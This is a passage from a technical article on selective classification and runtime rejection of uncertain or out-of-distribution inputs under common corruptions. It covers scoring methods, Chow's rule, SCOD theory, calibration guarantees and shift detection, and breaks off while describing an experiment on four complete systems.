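# Rejecting uncertain or unfamiliar inputs at runtime, and how much it improves robustness to common corruptions

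## What rejecting an input means and how its benefit is measured

Classification with a reject option, also called selective classification or abstention, lets a machine-learning system withhold an answer. The model still produces a prediction for every input, but a runtime monitor also computes a score for that input and compares it with a preset threshold. If the score lies beyond the threshold, the system discards the prediction and either hands the decision to a person, switches to a simpler system or stops the machine. The idea was about sixty years old when *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to the many-layered networks that now do most recognition of images, speech and text. It appeals most where inputs are degraded, such as blurred photographs, sentences with typos or recordings with echo.

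A network that classifies photographs of animals might receive a picture of a dog blurred by camera movement. It assigns a share to each animal it knows: 0.55 for dog, 0.30 for wolf, and the rest spread across the others. Its prediction is "dog". The monitor subtracts the largest share from one to get an uncertainty score of 0.45. This is above the operators' threshold of 0.40, so the system rejects the photograph and passes it to a person, even though the prediction was correct. Without the blur, the share for dog might have been 0.70 and the score 0.30, and the system would have answered "dog".

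### Common corruptions and their severity

The smear is a common corruption, a naturally occurring degradation of an input that leaves the correct answer unchanged. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) stresses that nobody designs such corruptions to fool the network. This distinguishes them from adversarial examples, which an attacker alters on purpose.

The model for most later tests is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by damaging photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 classes. It has fifteen types of corruption in four groups:

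- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion (the camera moves quickly) and zoom (it moves rapidly towards an object).
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and the artefacts of JPEG compression.

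Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 corruptions in all. The rules discourage training on them because the benchmark is meant to test networks on unfamiliar corruptions.

Its basic measure is average accuracy, or how often f(c(x)) = y across all photographs x and corruptions c, where f is the network and y is the label of the clean photograph. To make easy and hard corruptions comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network. ResNet-50, the best of the seven networks in their main comparison, made on average 77% as many errors as AlexNet. Those networks are long out of date, but the corruptions are still in use. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) applies three of them, at all five levels, to models that match images with text.

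Corruption tests for text and audio define severity in their own ways. *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses three levels instead of five. Its misspelling corruption replaces a word with a common misspelling with probability 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0, and its background noise corruption lowers a recording's signal-to-noise ratio to 10, 5 or 2. Severity levels from different tests are therefore not directly comparable.

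The definition fits less well when corruption is severe. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does. In thick enough fog, the photograph still shows a dog, but no observer could tell, so rejection is the best any system can do. When the corruption is mild and a person would name the animal at once, rejection only works around a weakness of the model.

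### Two ways for an input to be unfamiliar

Statisticians call this kind of corruption a covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. The causes it lists include cameras that produce blurred images and more rain or fog than the designers anticipated.

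Semantic shift occurs when a model receives inputs whose true class it was not trained to recognise. One example is a fox shown to a network trained only on dogs, wolves and cats. Another can be a Chinese traffic sign encountered by a car developed for European roads, a case that Hodge and colleagues describe. Every class the model can choose is wrong, so rejecting the input loses no correct answer. The blurred dog is different because "dog" is one of the model's classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that, in theory, the best possible classifier stays the same under covariate shift. Real networks still fail because training fits them to clean photographs and does little to determine how they behave on blurred ones.

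This difference makes the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) ambiguous. Broadly, it covers any input drawn from a different distribution than the training data, including blurred photographs. *COOkeD* (2025) uses the term more narrowly. It holds that OOD detection should find only new classes, and it counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because the classifier should handle them. Under this definition, a detector can score well partly by accepting blurred photographs of dogs. Whether a runtime monitor should accept them depends on whether the classifier labels them correctly.

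An input can look unusual when its content is familiar, and vice versa. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) distinguishes low-level anomalies, such as typos or texture defects, from semantic ones, such as a dog among cats. In raw pixels, a dog can resemble a cat with similar fur more than cats of different breeds resemble each other. Many OOD scores therefore use a network's internal values instead of the raw image.

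### Scores for uncertainty

An uncertainty score says how unsure the model is of its answer. The cheapest one reads the final layer, which gives each class k a raw number z(k). The softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum over all classes j.

The largest share is the maximum softmax probability, and one minus that share is the score in the dog example. (Some authors use the largest share itself and reject when it is too low, which comes to the same thing.)

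The share a classifier gives its top class is a poor estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top class received 91% on average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the top class averaged 80% even when the answer was wrong. But the share still ranked answers well. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong CIFAR-10 answer, the right one had the higher share about 93% of the time. Rejection by threshold depends only on the ranking, so the share can still be useful for it.

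Another approach is to ask the network several times. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass. Engineers normally stop using it once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and running the same input T times, a procedure known as Monte Carlo dropout. Each run uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different output y(t). The score is the spread of these outputs:

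variance = (1/T) Σ (y(t) − ȳ)², where ȳ is the mean of the T outputs.

For class labels, a simpler measure is the variation ratio, 1 − m/T, where m is the number of runs that gave the most common answer and T is the total number of runs. If 32 of 50 runs output "dog", the ratio is 0.36. Wang and colleagues replaced the count of disagreements with a distance between outputs, because when the output is a steering angle or a sentence, two runs rarely match exactly.

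Gal and Ghahramani showed the effect on a handwritten 1 that they rotated in steps, producing twelve images. The network read the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Near the images where the prediction changed, the outputs varied so much between runs that the ranges for different classes overlapped, although a single run could still give one class a probability close to 100%. They suggested that a person should label such images.

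A simple score can work better than a more elaborate one. When Geifman and El-Yaniv let a network answer only the 60% of ImageNet photographs with the best scores, its error was 10% with the plain softmax score and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout. On two smaller sets of photographs, the two scores performed almost equally well.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how different an input is from the training data, rather than how sure the model is. It is usually computed from h(x), the list of numbers that represents the input x in a hidden layer of the network. If each list is treated as a point in space, photographs of dogs tend to form one cluster and photographs of cats another.

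Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured the distance from a new point to the nearest cloud. They computed the mean μ(c) of each class c in the training data and one covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, that records how far the points usually stray in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

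d(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ(c))ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ(c)).

With the matrix S⁻¹, a step of a given length adds less to the distance in directions where the training points vary more. Lee and colleagues tested this distance on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the foreign inputs. At a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar test images, using the maximum softmax probability rejected 32% of the house numbers, using the plain distance rejected 55%, and using a tuned version with several layers rejected 96%. House numbers are a semantic shift, however, so these results do not necessarily carry over to corrupted images of familiar classes, such as a blurred dog.

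Kernel density estimation drops the assumption that each class forms one regular cloud. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, placed a small bump on every training point of the predicted class and added up the heights of the bumps at the new point. Averaged over the n training points x(i) of that class, the density is

K(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(x(i))‖² / σ²).

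A low density means the input is unfamiliar. Choosing the width σ takes care, because narrow bumps leave gaps between training points and wide ones smooth out the differences in density.

Maximum softmax probability and dropout variation therefore measure uncertainty, while Mahalanobis distance and kernel density measure unfamiliarity. Feinman and colleagues used both kinds of score to detect adversarial images, but their reason applies more generally. Two inputs can be equally far from the nearest training points and still differ greatly in uncertainty. A fairly clear photograph of an animal halfway between dog and wolf may be close to the training data and leave the network uncertain, whereas pure noise may be far from all the training data and still get a maximum softmax probability of 91%. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Hendrycks and Gimpel used the softmax score to detect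 unfamiliar inputs as well as errors. Unusual inputs are also not necessarily the ones a model gets wrong, and how best to combine the two kinds of score is a separate problem.

### Coverage, selective risk and a thousand inputs

Whatever the score, the threshold divides inputs into those the system answers and those it rejects. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = inputs answered / all inputs

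selective risk = wrong answers given / inputs answered

Accuracy on the answered inputs is one minus the selective risk. If the system answers nothing, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports the risk as undefined. Reporting zero would make a monitor that rejected everything look perfect. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model can raise its accuracy by rejecting most inputs, so the aim is to reject as few as possible while keeping accuracy high.

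Moving the threshold changes both coverage and selective risk, and the risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv give several points on this curve for a CIFAR-10 network tested on clean photographs. Its error was about 6.5% when it classified every photograph, 4.9% at 96% coverage, 2.6% at 90%, and 0.9% at 79%.

"Coverage" also has another meaning in this literature. Some systems return a set of candidate classes instead of one answer, and coverage then means how often the set contains the true class, not how many inputs get an answer. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, this coverage falls from 0.885 to 0.700 for one family of models as severity rises from 1 to 5.

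Suppose a network receives 1,000 corrupted inputs and gets 800 right. A monitor rejects 100 of the 1,000 inputs, including 60 that the network would have gotten wrong. The table compares this monitor with three other policies.

| Policy | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy on answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 100% | 80.0% |
| Reject 100 at random (on average) | 900 | 720 | 180 | 90% | 80.0% |
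| Reject 100 by score | 900 | 760 | 140 | 90% | 84.4% |
| Reject 100 wrong answers | 900 | 800 | 100 | 90% | 88.9% |

Rejecting inputs at random leaves accuracy unchanged, so a useful score must do better than that. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use perfect rejection as the upper limit. If the network's accuracy on all inputs is a, perfect rejection at coverage c raises accuracy on the accepted inputs to a/c, or to 100% once c is no larger than a. In the example, a is 0.8 and c is 0.9, so the limit is 88.9%. The monitor gained 4.4 of the possible 8.9 percentage points, or half.

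The number of correct answers, however, fell from 800 to 760, because the monitor rejected 40 correct answers along with 60 errors. When the network is more accurate, rejection can withhold many more correct answers for each error it prevents. Gogulapati's classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 clean photographs. When it used one uncertainty score to reject inputs, it answered 84.8% of them with an error rate of 2.05%, which avoided about 534 errors and withheld about 984 correct answers. Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how serious an error is and on the fallback. In the first example, if a person handles the 100 rejected inputs and gets them all right, the whole system gives 860 correct answers. If the fallback is to stop, the total stays at 760.

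Rejection makes the accepted answers more reliable, but it does not make the model better at corrupted inputs, because the network still makes the same prediction for the same blurred photograph. On the measure that Hendrycks and Dietterich defined, which counts every corrupted input, the example falls from 80% to 76% if a rejection counts as a missing answer. When a test mixes clean and corrupted inputs, accuracy on accepted inputs can also rise simply because the corrupted ones are rejected. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 inputs were clean, with 95% right, and 500 were blurred, with 65% right, so that the total right is again 800. Rejecting every blurred photograph would give 95% accuracy at 50% coverage, with no blurred photographs answered.

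## Theory: the best rule for rejecting, and what it can guarantee

Choosing a threshold implies a judgment about how bad a rejection is compared with a wrong answer. In the example of the blurred dog, a threshold of 0.40 makes sense if passing the photograph to a person is 40% as bad as answering wrongly. C. K. Chow studied this trade-off for machines that read characters, in papers from 1957 and 1970, and the rule that resolves it is called Chow's rule.

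### Chow's rule

Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1 and a rejection cost a fixed amount c between 0 and 1. For an input x, write p(y|x) for the true probability that label y is correct. If the system answers with label k, it is wrong with probability 1 − p(k|x), and this is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable label. Its expected cost is the conditional risk:

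r(x) = 1 − max over y of p(y|x).

A rejection has the same loss, c, for every input, so the system should reject x when r(x) > c and answer otherwise. This rule picks the option with the lower expected loss for each input, so no other rule can have a lower average loss. At c = 0.1, the system answers only if the best label has a probability of at least 0.9. With two classes, r(x) never exceeds 0.5, so rejecting never reduces the expected loss when c is 0.5 or more.

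Operators often know what share of inputs their staff can review, such as one in ten, better than they know their costs. For this case, *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) minimises errors under a cap on the share of rejections. The solution has the same form. The system rejects the inputs with the highest conditional risk until it reaches the cap.

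Chow's rule uses true probabilities, whereas a network supplies only softmax shares. Under a cap on rejections, the shares only need to rank inputs correctly, but under a fixed cost their values must also be accurate. Suppose a rejection has cost c = 0.2 and the network gives "dog" a share of 0.91 when the true probability is 0.6. The system answers at an expected cost of 0.4, twice the cost of rejecting. If the network exaggerated in the same way on every input, a stricter threshold would correct the error. But a share of 0.9 may correspond to 90% accuracy on clean photographs and 60% on blurred ones, in which case no single threshold suits both.

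Even with perfect probabilities, Chow's rule can also accept inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Suppose the network whose only classes are dog, wolf and cat is given a photograph of a fox. If 97% of the familiar photographs that look like this one show dogs, r(x) is 0.03 and the rule accepts the answer "dog". The 97% is correct only given that the animal is one of the three. Narasimhan and colleagues show that an input x can deserve rejection even when its most likely label has a probability close to 1, if x is far more common among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones.

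### The best rule when some inputs are foreign

Researchers call the combined problem selective classification with out-of-distribution data, or SCOD. Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores*, describe a system that receives some familiar inputs, from the training distribution, and some foreign ones, from a distribution whose true classes the network never learned. The system should avoid answering a familiar input wrongly or answering a foreign input at all. A detector must therefore separate the familiar inputs that the network would get right from all other inputs, but it need not separate foreign inputs from familiar ones that the network would get wrong, since the system should reject both.

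The best rule again comes from comparing two costs at each x. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of familiar and foreign inputs, which say how often each source produces an input like x. Narasimhan and colleagues give a weight c_in to rejecting a familiar input, c_out to answering a foreign one, and the remainder, 1 − c_in − c_out, to a wrong answer on a familiar one. The two options then contribute:

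answer: (1 − c_in − c_out) · p_in(x) · r(x) + c_out · p_out(x)

reject: c_in · p_in(x)

Dividing both lines by p_in(x) gives the rule. The system should reject x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · r(x) + c_out · g(x) > c_in, where g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x).

Here r(x) is the conditional risk on familiar data, and g(x) is the likelihood ratio of foreign to familiar data. If c_out is zero, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to one, the conditional risk term becomes zero and the system rejects on unfamiliarity alone.

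Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reached the same kind of rule from a different starting point. They require the system to accept at least a share t of the familiar inputs. Subject to that, they minimise (1 − α) times the selective risk on familiar inputs plus α times the share of foreign inputs accepted. For α below 1, the best score is

s(x) = r(x) + [α · t / (1 − α)] · g(x),

and the system rejects x when s(x) exceeds a threshold. This version does not depend on how many foreign inputs will turn up after deployment, which operators seldom know. It also holds for any classifier, however poor, as long as r(x) is the true risk of that classifier's own answers.

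Three invented photographs show what each score misses. Let the combined score be r(x) + 0.5 · g(x), with a threshold of 0.40. The matching threshold is 0.40 for a monitor that uses only r(x) and 0.80 for one that uses only g(x).

| Photograph | r(x) | g(x) | Combined score | Monitor using r(x) only | Monitor using g(x) only | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a dog–wolf cross | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.46 | reject | answer | reject |
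| Fox that looks like a dog | 0.03 | 3.00 | 1.53 | answer | reject | reject |
| Rare dog breed in an odd pose | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | answer | answer | reject |

The cross is ambiguous but looks like the training data, so only the uncertainty score flags it, while the fox gets a confident answer and is flagged only by the likelihood ratio. The rare breed is mildly unusual on both measures but exceeds neither threshold, so a system that rejects when either monitor flags an input still accepts it. A stricter uncertainty threshold of 0.24 would catch the rare breed, but it would also reject an ordinary photograph with r(x) = 0.30 and g(x) near zero, which the combined rule answers.

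### Four practical combinations

Nobody knows r(x) or g(x) exactly, so practical methods work with estimates, and they differ in how they obtain and combine them.

Xia and Bouganis started from a defect in existing OOD detectors, which can be worse than the maximum softmax probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. They trained a ResNet-50 network on 200 classes of photographs and measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 90.4% for the maximum softmax probability and 82.1% for energy, a popular OOD score that uses the class numbers before the softmax step. Energy was slightly better at ranking right answers above foreign inputs (92.7% against 91.5%).

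Their remedy, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), leaves the softmax score almost alone until an input looks clearly strange. Let u(x) be one minus the maximum softmax probability, and let v(x) be a second score that is lower for unfamiliar inputs, such as the total size of the network's hidden-layer values. Written as an uncertainty score, the combination is

u(x) · (1 + exp(−b · (v(x) − a))).

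Both a and b are set from familiar data. The value of a is three standard deviations below the mean of v, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. For an input with an average v, the factor in brackets is about 1.05, so the decision depends almost entirely on the softmax score. The factor rises to 2 when v is three standard deviations below the mean, and to about 21 when it is six below.

This caution limits the harm from a poor second score. One of the second scores they tried, which measures how far an image's hidden-layer values lie from the main directions of the training data, did worse than chance on frames from colonoscopy videos. The combination still ranked correctly classified images above these frames 95.5% of the time, against 95.8% for the softmax score alone. On images of random noise, where the same second score worked well, the combination raised the figure from 89.3%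 to 98.2%.

But multiplication can fail when the network is very confident, because a u(x) near zero can keep the score low even when g(x) is large. If the fox has u(x) = 0.03 and lies six standard deviations out, SIRC raises its score to 0.63 and the system rejects it at a threshold of 0.40. If u(x) is 0.001 instead, the score reaches only 0.02 and the system answers "dog". A sum would avoid this problem, because a large g(x) is enough by itself to cause a rejection. Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues both point out that SIRC does not have the form of the best rule.

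Narasimhan and colleagues instead use a plug-in method, which puts estimates straight into the formula for the best rule. The simpler version uses existing scores: the maximum softmax probability for the first term and a converted OOD score for the second. They proved that its extra expected loss over the best rule is at most a fixed multiple of the errors in the two estimates. The other version also learns from a mix of familiar and foreign unlabelled inputs collected "in the wild". A second output of the network learns to distinguish these wild inputs from the training data, and a correction then accounts for the familiar inputs among them.

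They tested both versions on networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with foreign images making up half of the test. They measured the area under a risk–coverage curve that penalizes both errors and accepted foreign images, so lower is better. When the foreign images were house numbers, the area was 0.307 for the softmax score alone, 0.258 for SIRC and 0.205 for the simple plug-in rule. SIRC and the plug-in rule used the same second score. On ImageNet, the plug-in rule did best on five of eight foreign sets. It did worse than SIRC on photographs of textures (0.252 against 0.219), because its estimate of unfamiliarity was poor there and a sum gives a poor estimate more influence. The version trained on wild data did well when those data resembled the foreign images in the test, but the simple version was often better when they did not.

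Franc and colleagues put most of their effort into estimating g(x). Their method, POSCOD, has four steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual and take one minus its maximum softmax probability as the estimate of r(x).
2. Pool the training inputs with an unlabelled mixture of familiar and foreign inputs, and train a second model to tell which pool each input came from.
3. Convert that model's output into an estimate of g(x), correcting for the familiar inputs in the mixture.
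4. Add the two estimates with the weight from the formula, and set the threshold on familiar data so that the system accepts the required share.

On ImageNet with a set of hard, similar-looking foreign classes, this sum had an average risk of 6.4% over all thresholds, compared with 14.3% for SIRC with the same estimate of g(x) and 17.5% for the softmax score alone. The conditions were favourable, because the second model could train on up to half of the available foreign photographs before its test on the rest. With ready-made OOD scores, the sum lost its advantage and SIRC sometimes beat it. An operator who has no sample of the foreign inputs therefore has little reason to expect the theoretically best formula to perform best.

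*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) treats rejection as one more class. The common method it aims to replace uses only an OOD score, rejecting inputs that score above the 95th percentile of familiar inputs and classifying the rest. (The paper traces this method to Chow, although Chow's rule is based on the probability of error, not unfamiliarity.) The new method labels the 5% most unfamiliar inputs in a validation set "reject", then fits a curve to the labelled set to convert the OOD score into a number on the same scale as the class scores. The system rejects an input when this number is larger than every class score, so a moderately unusual input can still be classified if it strongly matches a known class.

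Compared with the common recipe, the method reduced errors on most sets of new classes. On one set of plant and animal photographs, for example, it cut the error from 51.8% to 48.3% with one OOD score and from 58.5% to 51.1% with another. On ImageNet-C, the benchmark of corrupted photographs, the error rose by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points with all four OOD scores, from starting levels between 68% and 77%. These small increases show that a better rule for rejecting new classes is not necessarily better for corrupted photographs of known classes.

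### Why corrupted inputs need a different rule

SCOD penalizes the system for every out-of-distribution input it answers. This is appropriate for the fox, but not for the blurred dog, which the system may still classify correctly. Suppose a network gets 800 of 1,000 blurred photographs right. Answering them all produces 200 errors, but if the designers treat blurred photographs as out-of-distribution, the SCOD formula counts 1,000 penalties. A monitor tuned to that formula can then score very well by withholding 800 correct answers.

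Under a pure covariate shift, let q(x) be the density of inputs after deployment, including corrupted ones, and let e(x) be the true probability that the network's answer to x is wrong. Answering adds q(x) · e(x) to the average loss, and rejecting adds q(x) · c. The density cancels when the two are compared, so the system should reject when e(x) > c. This is Chow's rule again, and it has no term for how unfamiliar x is.

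An OOD score can still help, because it may show where the softmax shares are unreliable. In the example above, where a share of 0.9 goes with only 60% accuracy on blurred photographs, a monitor that recognises blur can set the estimated risk at 0.4 instead of 0.1. To learn that correction, the designers need labelled corrupted inputs, or at least a good estimate of how fast accuracy falls as inputs become stranger. The weight on g(x) in the SCOD formula does not provide the correction, because it reflects the penalty for answering foreign inputs and how many familiar inputs the system must accept.

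### A guarantee from a calibration sample

The formulas so far describe the best rule without promising any particular error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to turn a target into a promise. Their method takes a finished classifier, any confidence score, a maximum selective risk such as 2%, and a labelled calibration sample that the classifier did not train on. It sorts the sample by confidence and searches for a threshold by repeated halving, which takes about 13 steps for 5,000 examples. At each step it counts the errors among the n accepted examples and computes an upper bound b on the true error rate. If the count is k, b solves

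Σ over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ′,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate were b. With δ′ = 0.001 and no errors in 1,000 accepted examples, b is about 0.7%. The method splits the total permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among the steps, so that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

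In a test on CIFAR-10, with a target error of 2% and a failure probability of one in a thousand, the system answered 84.7% of new photographs with an error of 1.5%. With the same target, coverage fell on harder tasks, to 21% on CIFAR-100 and to 23% on ImageNet with an older network, VGG-16. The bound still holds when the confidence score is poor, but coverage is lower or the bound is far from the target.

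These guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the later inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, and corruption breaks that assumption. Suppose a threshold gives a 2% error on accepted clean photographs and 15% on accepted blurred ones. If half of the accepted photographs are blurred, the overall error is 8.5%, which doesn't violate the 2% guarantee because that guarantee covers only clean photographs. Including labelled blurred photographs in the calibration sample restores the guarantee, but only for that mixture of clean and blurred inputs, which a foggier month or a dirtier lens would change.

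### What familiar data alone cannot teach

In 2022, Fang and colleagues studied whether a system can learn OOD detection, and so which inputs to refuse, from familiar data alone. As Franc and colleagues summarise the result, no algorithm can do this if it must succeed for every possible pair of familiar and foreign distributions. Success here means "probably approximately correct" learning: given enough examples, the algorithm must come as close as desired to the best achievable performance, with as high a probability as desired.

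Franc and colleagues extended the result to SCOD, where it holds whenever the algorithm has at least two different rejection rules to choose from. For example, a system might be allowed to reject only 10% of familiar inputs. If the foreign inputs will be foxes, it should reject some reddish dogs that resemble them, but if they will be raccoons, it should reject some grey cats instead. The training photographs are identical in both cases, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which familiar inputs to reject, and more training photographs would not help.

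This rules out a guarantee without assumptions, but detectors can still work in practice because real foreign inputs are not chosen to be as hard to detect as possible. Many fall where training data are sparse, and distance-based scores rely on this. Success on one foreign set is therefore evidence only about that set and others like it, which is why results vary so much from test to test.

### Guarantees from unlabelled test inputs

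Stronger guarantees are possible if the algorithm can see the unlabeled inputs it will have to judge. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee for any distribution of test inputs. Their main result assumes that each input's correct label stays the same between training and testing, as under covariate shift, and that some classifier in the family being considered is correct on every input.

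The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on labelled data. It then searches the same family for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the test inputs. The perfectly correct classifier also agrees with h on all the training examples, so it is one of the candidates in the search. If the remaining inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a share ε of the test inputs, the search would have continued. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

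This approach suits corrupted inputs better than a test for unfamiliarity. If every plausible classifier still labels a blurred photo of a dog "dog", the photo can get an answer, however different it looks from the training photos. A model trained to tell test inputs from training inputs would detect the blur and reject the photo. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version of their algorithm that needs no labels, but warn that it may reject inputs unnecessarily.

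The guarantee bounds the rejection rate only on inputs like the training data. On test inputs, the rate is at most that bound plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If every test photograph is blurred and no training photograph was, the distance is 1 and the algorithm may reject everything. The error bound also counts wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, not just the answered ones. If the algorithm answers 10% of inputs and has a 5% error by this count, half of its answers are wrong.

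The guarantee also weakens with a higher VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. With a million labelled and a million unlabelled examples and d = 10, the theorem guarantees at most about 3.4% rejections on familiar inputs and 6.8% errors on test inputs. With the same number of examples, the bound exceeds 100% once d passes roughly 8,600, so it guarantees nothing for large neural networks, whose d is far higher. If even the best classifier in the family is wrong on 2% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections will both stay below 5%.

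Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten letters. They found a letter that the classifier misclassified and added thousands of nearly identical copies to the test set. An existing selective classifier, which judged each input separately, kept misclassifying the copies instead of rejecting them. A simple form of their algorithm rejected most of the copies because it could detect the unusual number of near-duplicates in the test set. As a natural parallel, they note that lung scans of patients with COVID-19 might look normal individually but suspicious as a group.

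### What a stream of inputs reveals

A single low confidence score is weak evidence that anything has changed, because some clean inputs also score low. Many low scores among recent inputs are stronger evidence. Suppose that 70% of clean photographs score above some threshold. If only 24 of the last 50 photographs do, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a set of 50 clean photographs would produce a count that low only about once in a thousand times.

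*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) builds a detector on this idea. The detector adapts the calibration method to coverage, the share of inputs that pass a threshold, so it needs no labels. It uses a sample of familiar inputs to derive a series of thresholds and a lower bound on the coverage familiar inputs should have at each one. After deployment, it measures coverage in the latest window of inputs and raises an alarm if coverage falls below the bounds by more than chance would explain.

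The detector was tested on ImageNet photographs altered by noise, rotation, zooming out and adversarial changes, and on sets of unusual natural images. With ResNet-50 and a window of 50 images, it ranked a shifted window above an unshifted one 95% of the time. Comparing average softmax scores did so 71% of the time with the same window size, and 88% with a window of 1,000. The stricter thresholds, which have lower coverage, explain part of the gain. In one example, about the normal share of photographs passed the most lenient threshold, and the shortfall was largest at the threshold that about 40% should have passed.

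A window-level alarm does not identify which photographs to refuse. It also does not show whether accuracy has fallen, since a network can become less confident and remain right. More dangerously, this detector will miss a corruption that leaves the network confident and wrong, because such a corruption does not reduce coverage.

To find out whether errors have increased, someone has to check some of the model's answers. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a procedure that computes an upper bound on the model's error rate from a labelled sample taken before deployment. As true labels arrive after deployment, either immediately or in delayed batches, the procedure updates a lower bound on the current error rate. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen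 by the operators. For example, if the upper bound is 6% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off only when the lower bound exceeds 11%. A light haze that changes the images but not the model's accuracy does not trigger the alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method lets operators check the error rate after every new label. With an ordinary statistical test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and a system that runs long enough will almost certainly raise one. Their method uses bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. If the error rate drifts, the method tracks its average since monitoring began.

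That average responds slowly to a late change. After 10,000 inputs at a 5% error rate, fog that raises the rate to 30% would have to last for about 3,200 inputs before the average passed 11%, and the lower bound would take even longer. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a remedy: start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur, rather than the probability of ever having one.

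Labels are easiest to get for the inputs that a system rejects, because the people who handle those cases label them as part of the job. But selective risk depends on the answers the system gave by itself, so to track it, operators also have to send a random sample of those answers for checking.

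## An experiment on four complete systems with corrupted images, text and speech

Chow's rule and related rules apply to a single model. Most products combine several models with ordinary software, and a wrong final output can start in any of these parts. Two papers took up this problem in December 2022. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues argued that engineers should judge how well a whole robot copes with unfamiliar inputs, instead of studying each learned component in isolation. In the other paper, Wang and colleagues corrupted the inputs of four working systems and scored the modules inside them for unfamiliarity and uncertainty. For one system, they also rejected the inputs with the worst scores and measured how much the output improved. They call the study exploratory, and its models are now old, but few other studies follow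 corrupted images, text and speech through complete systems.

### The systems, the corruptions and the scores

Wang and colleagues chose open-source systems that combine several modules and come with public data and ready-trained models:

- **Steering.** Three networks each look at two consecutive road images and predict a steering angle, and the system outputs the average. This design came second in a self-driving competition run by Udacity. The measure is the root mean square error, a typical gap between the predicted and the true angle.
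- **Tracking.** ByteTrack follows objects through a video. A detector draws boxes around the objects, and a tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next. The measure, MOTA, is one minus the number of misses, false detections and mismatched links divided by the number of objects.
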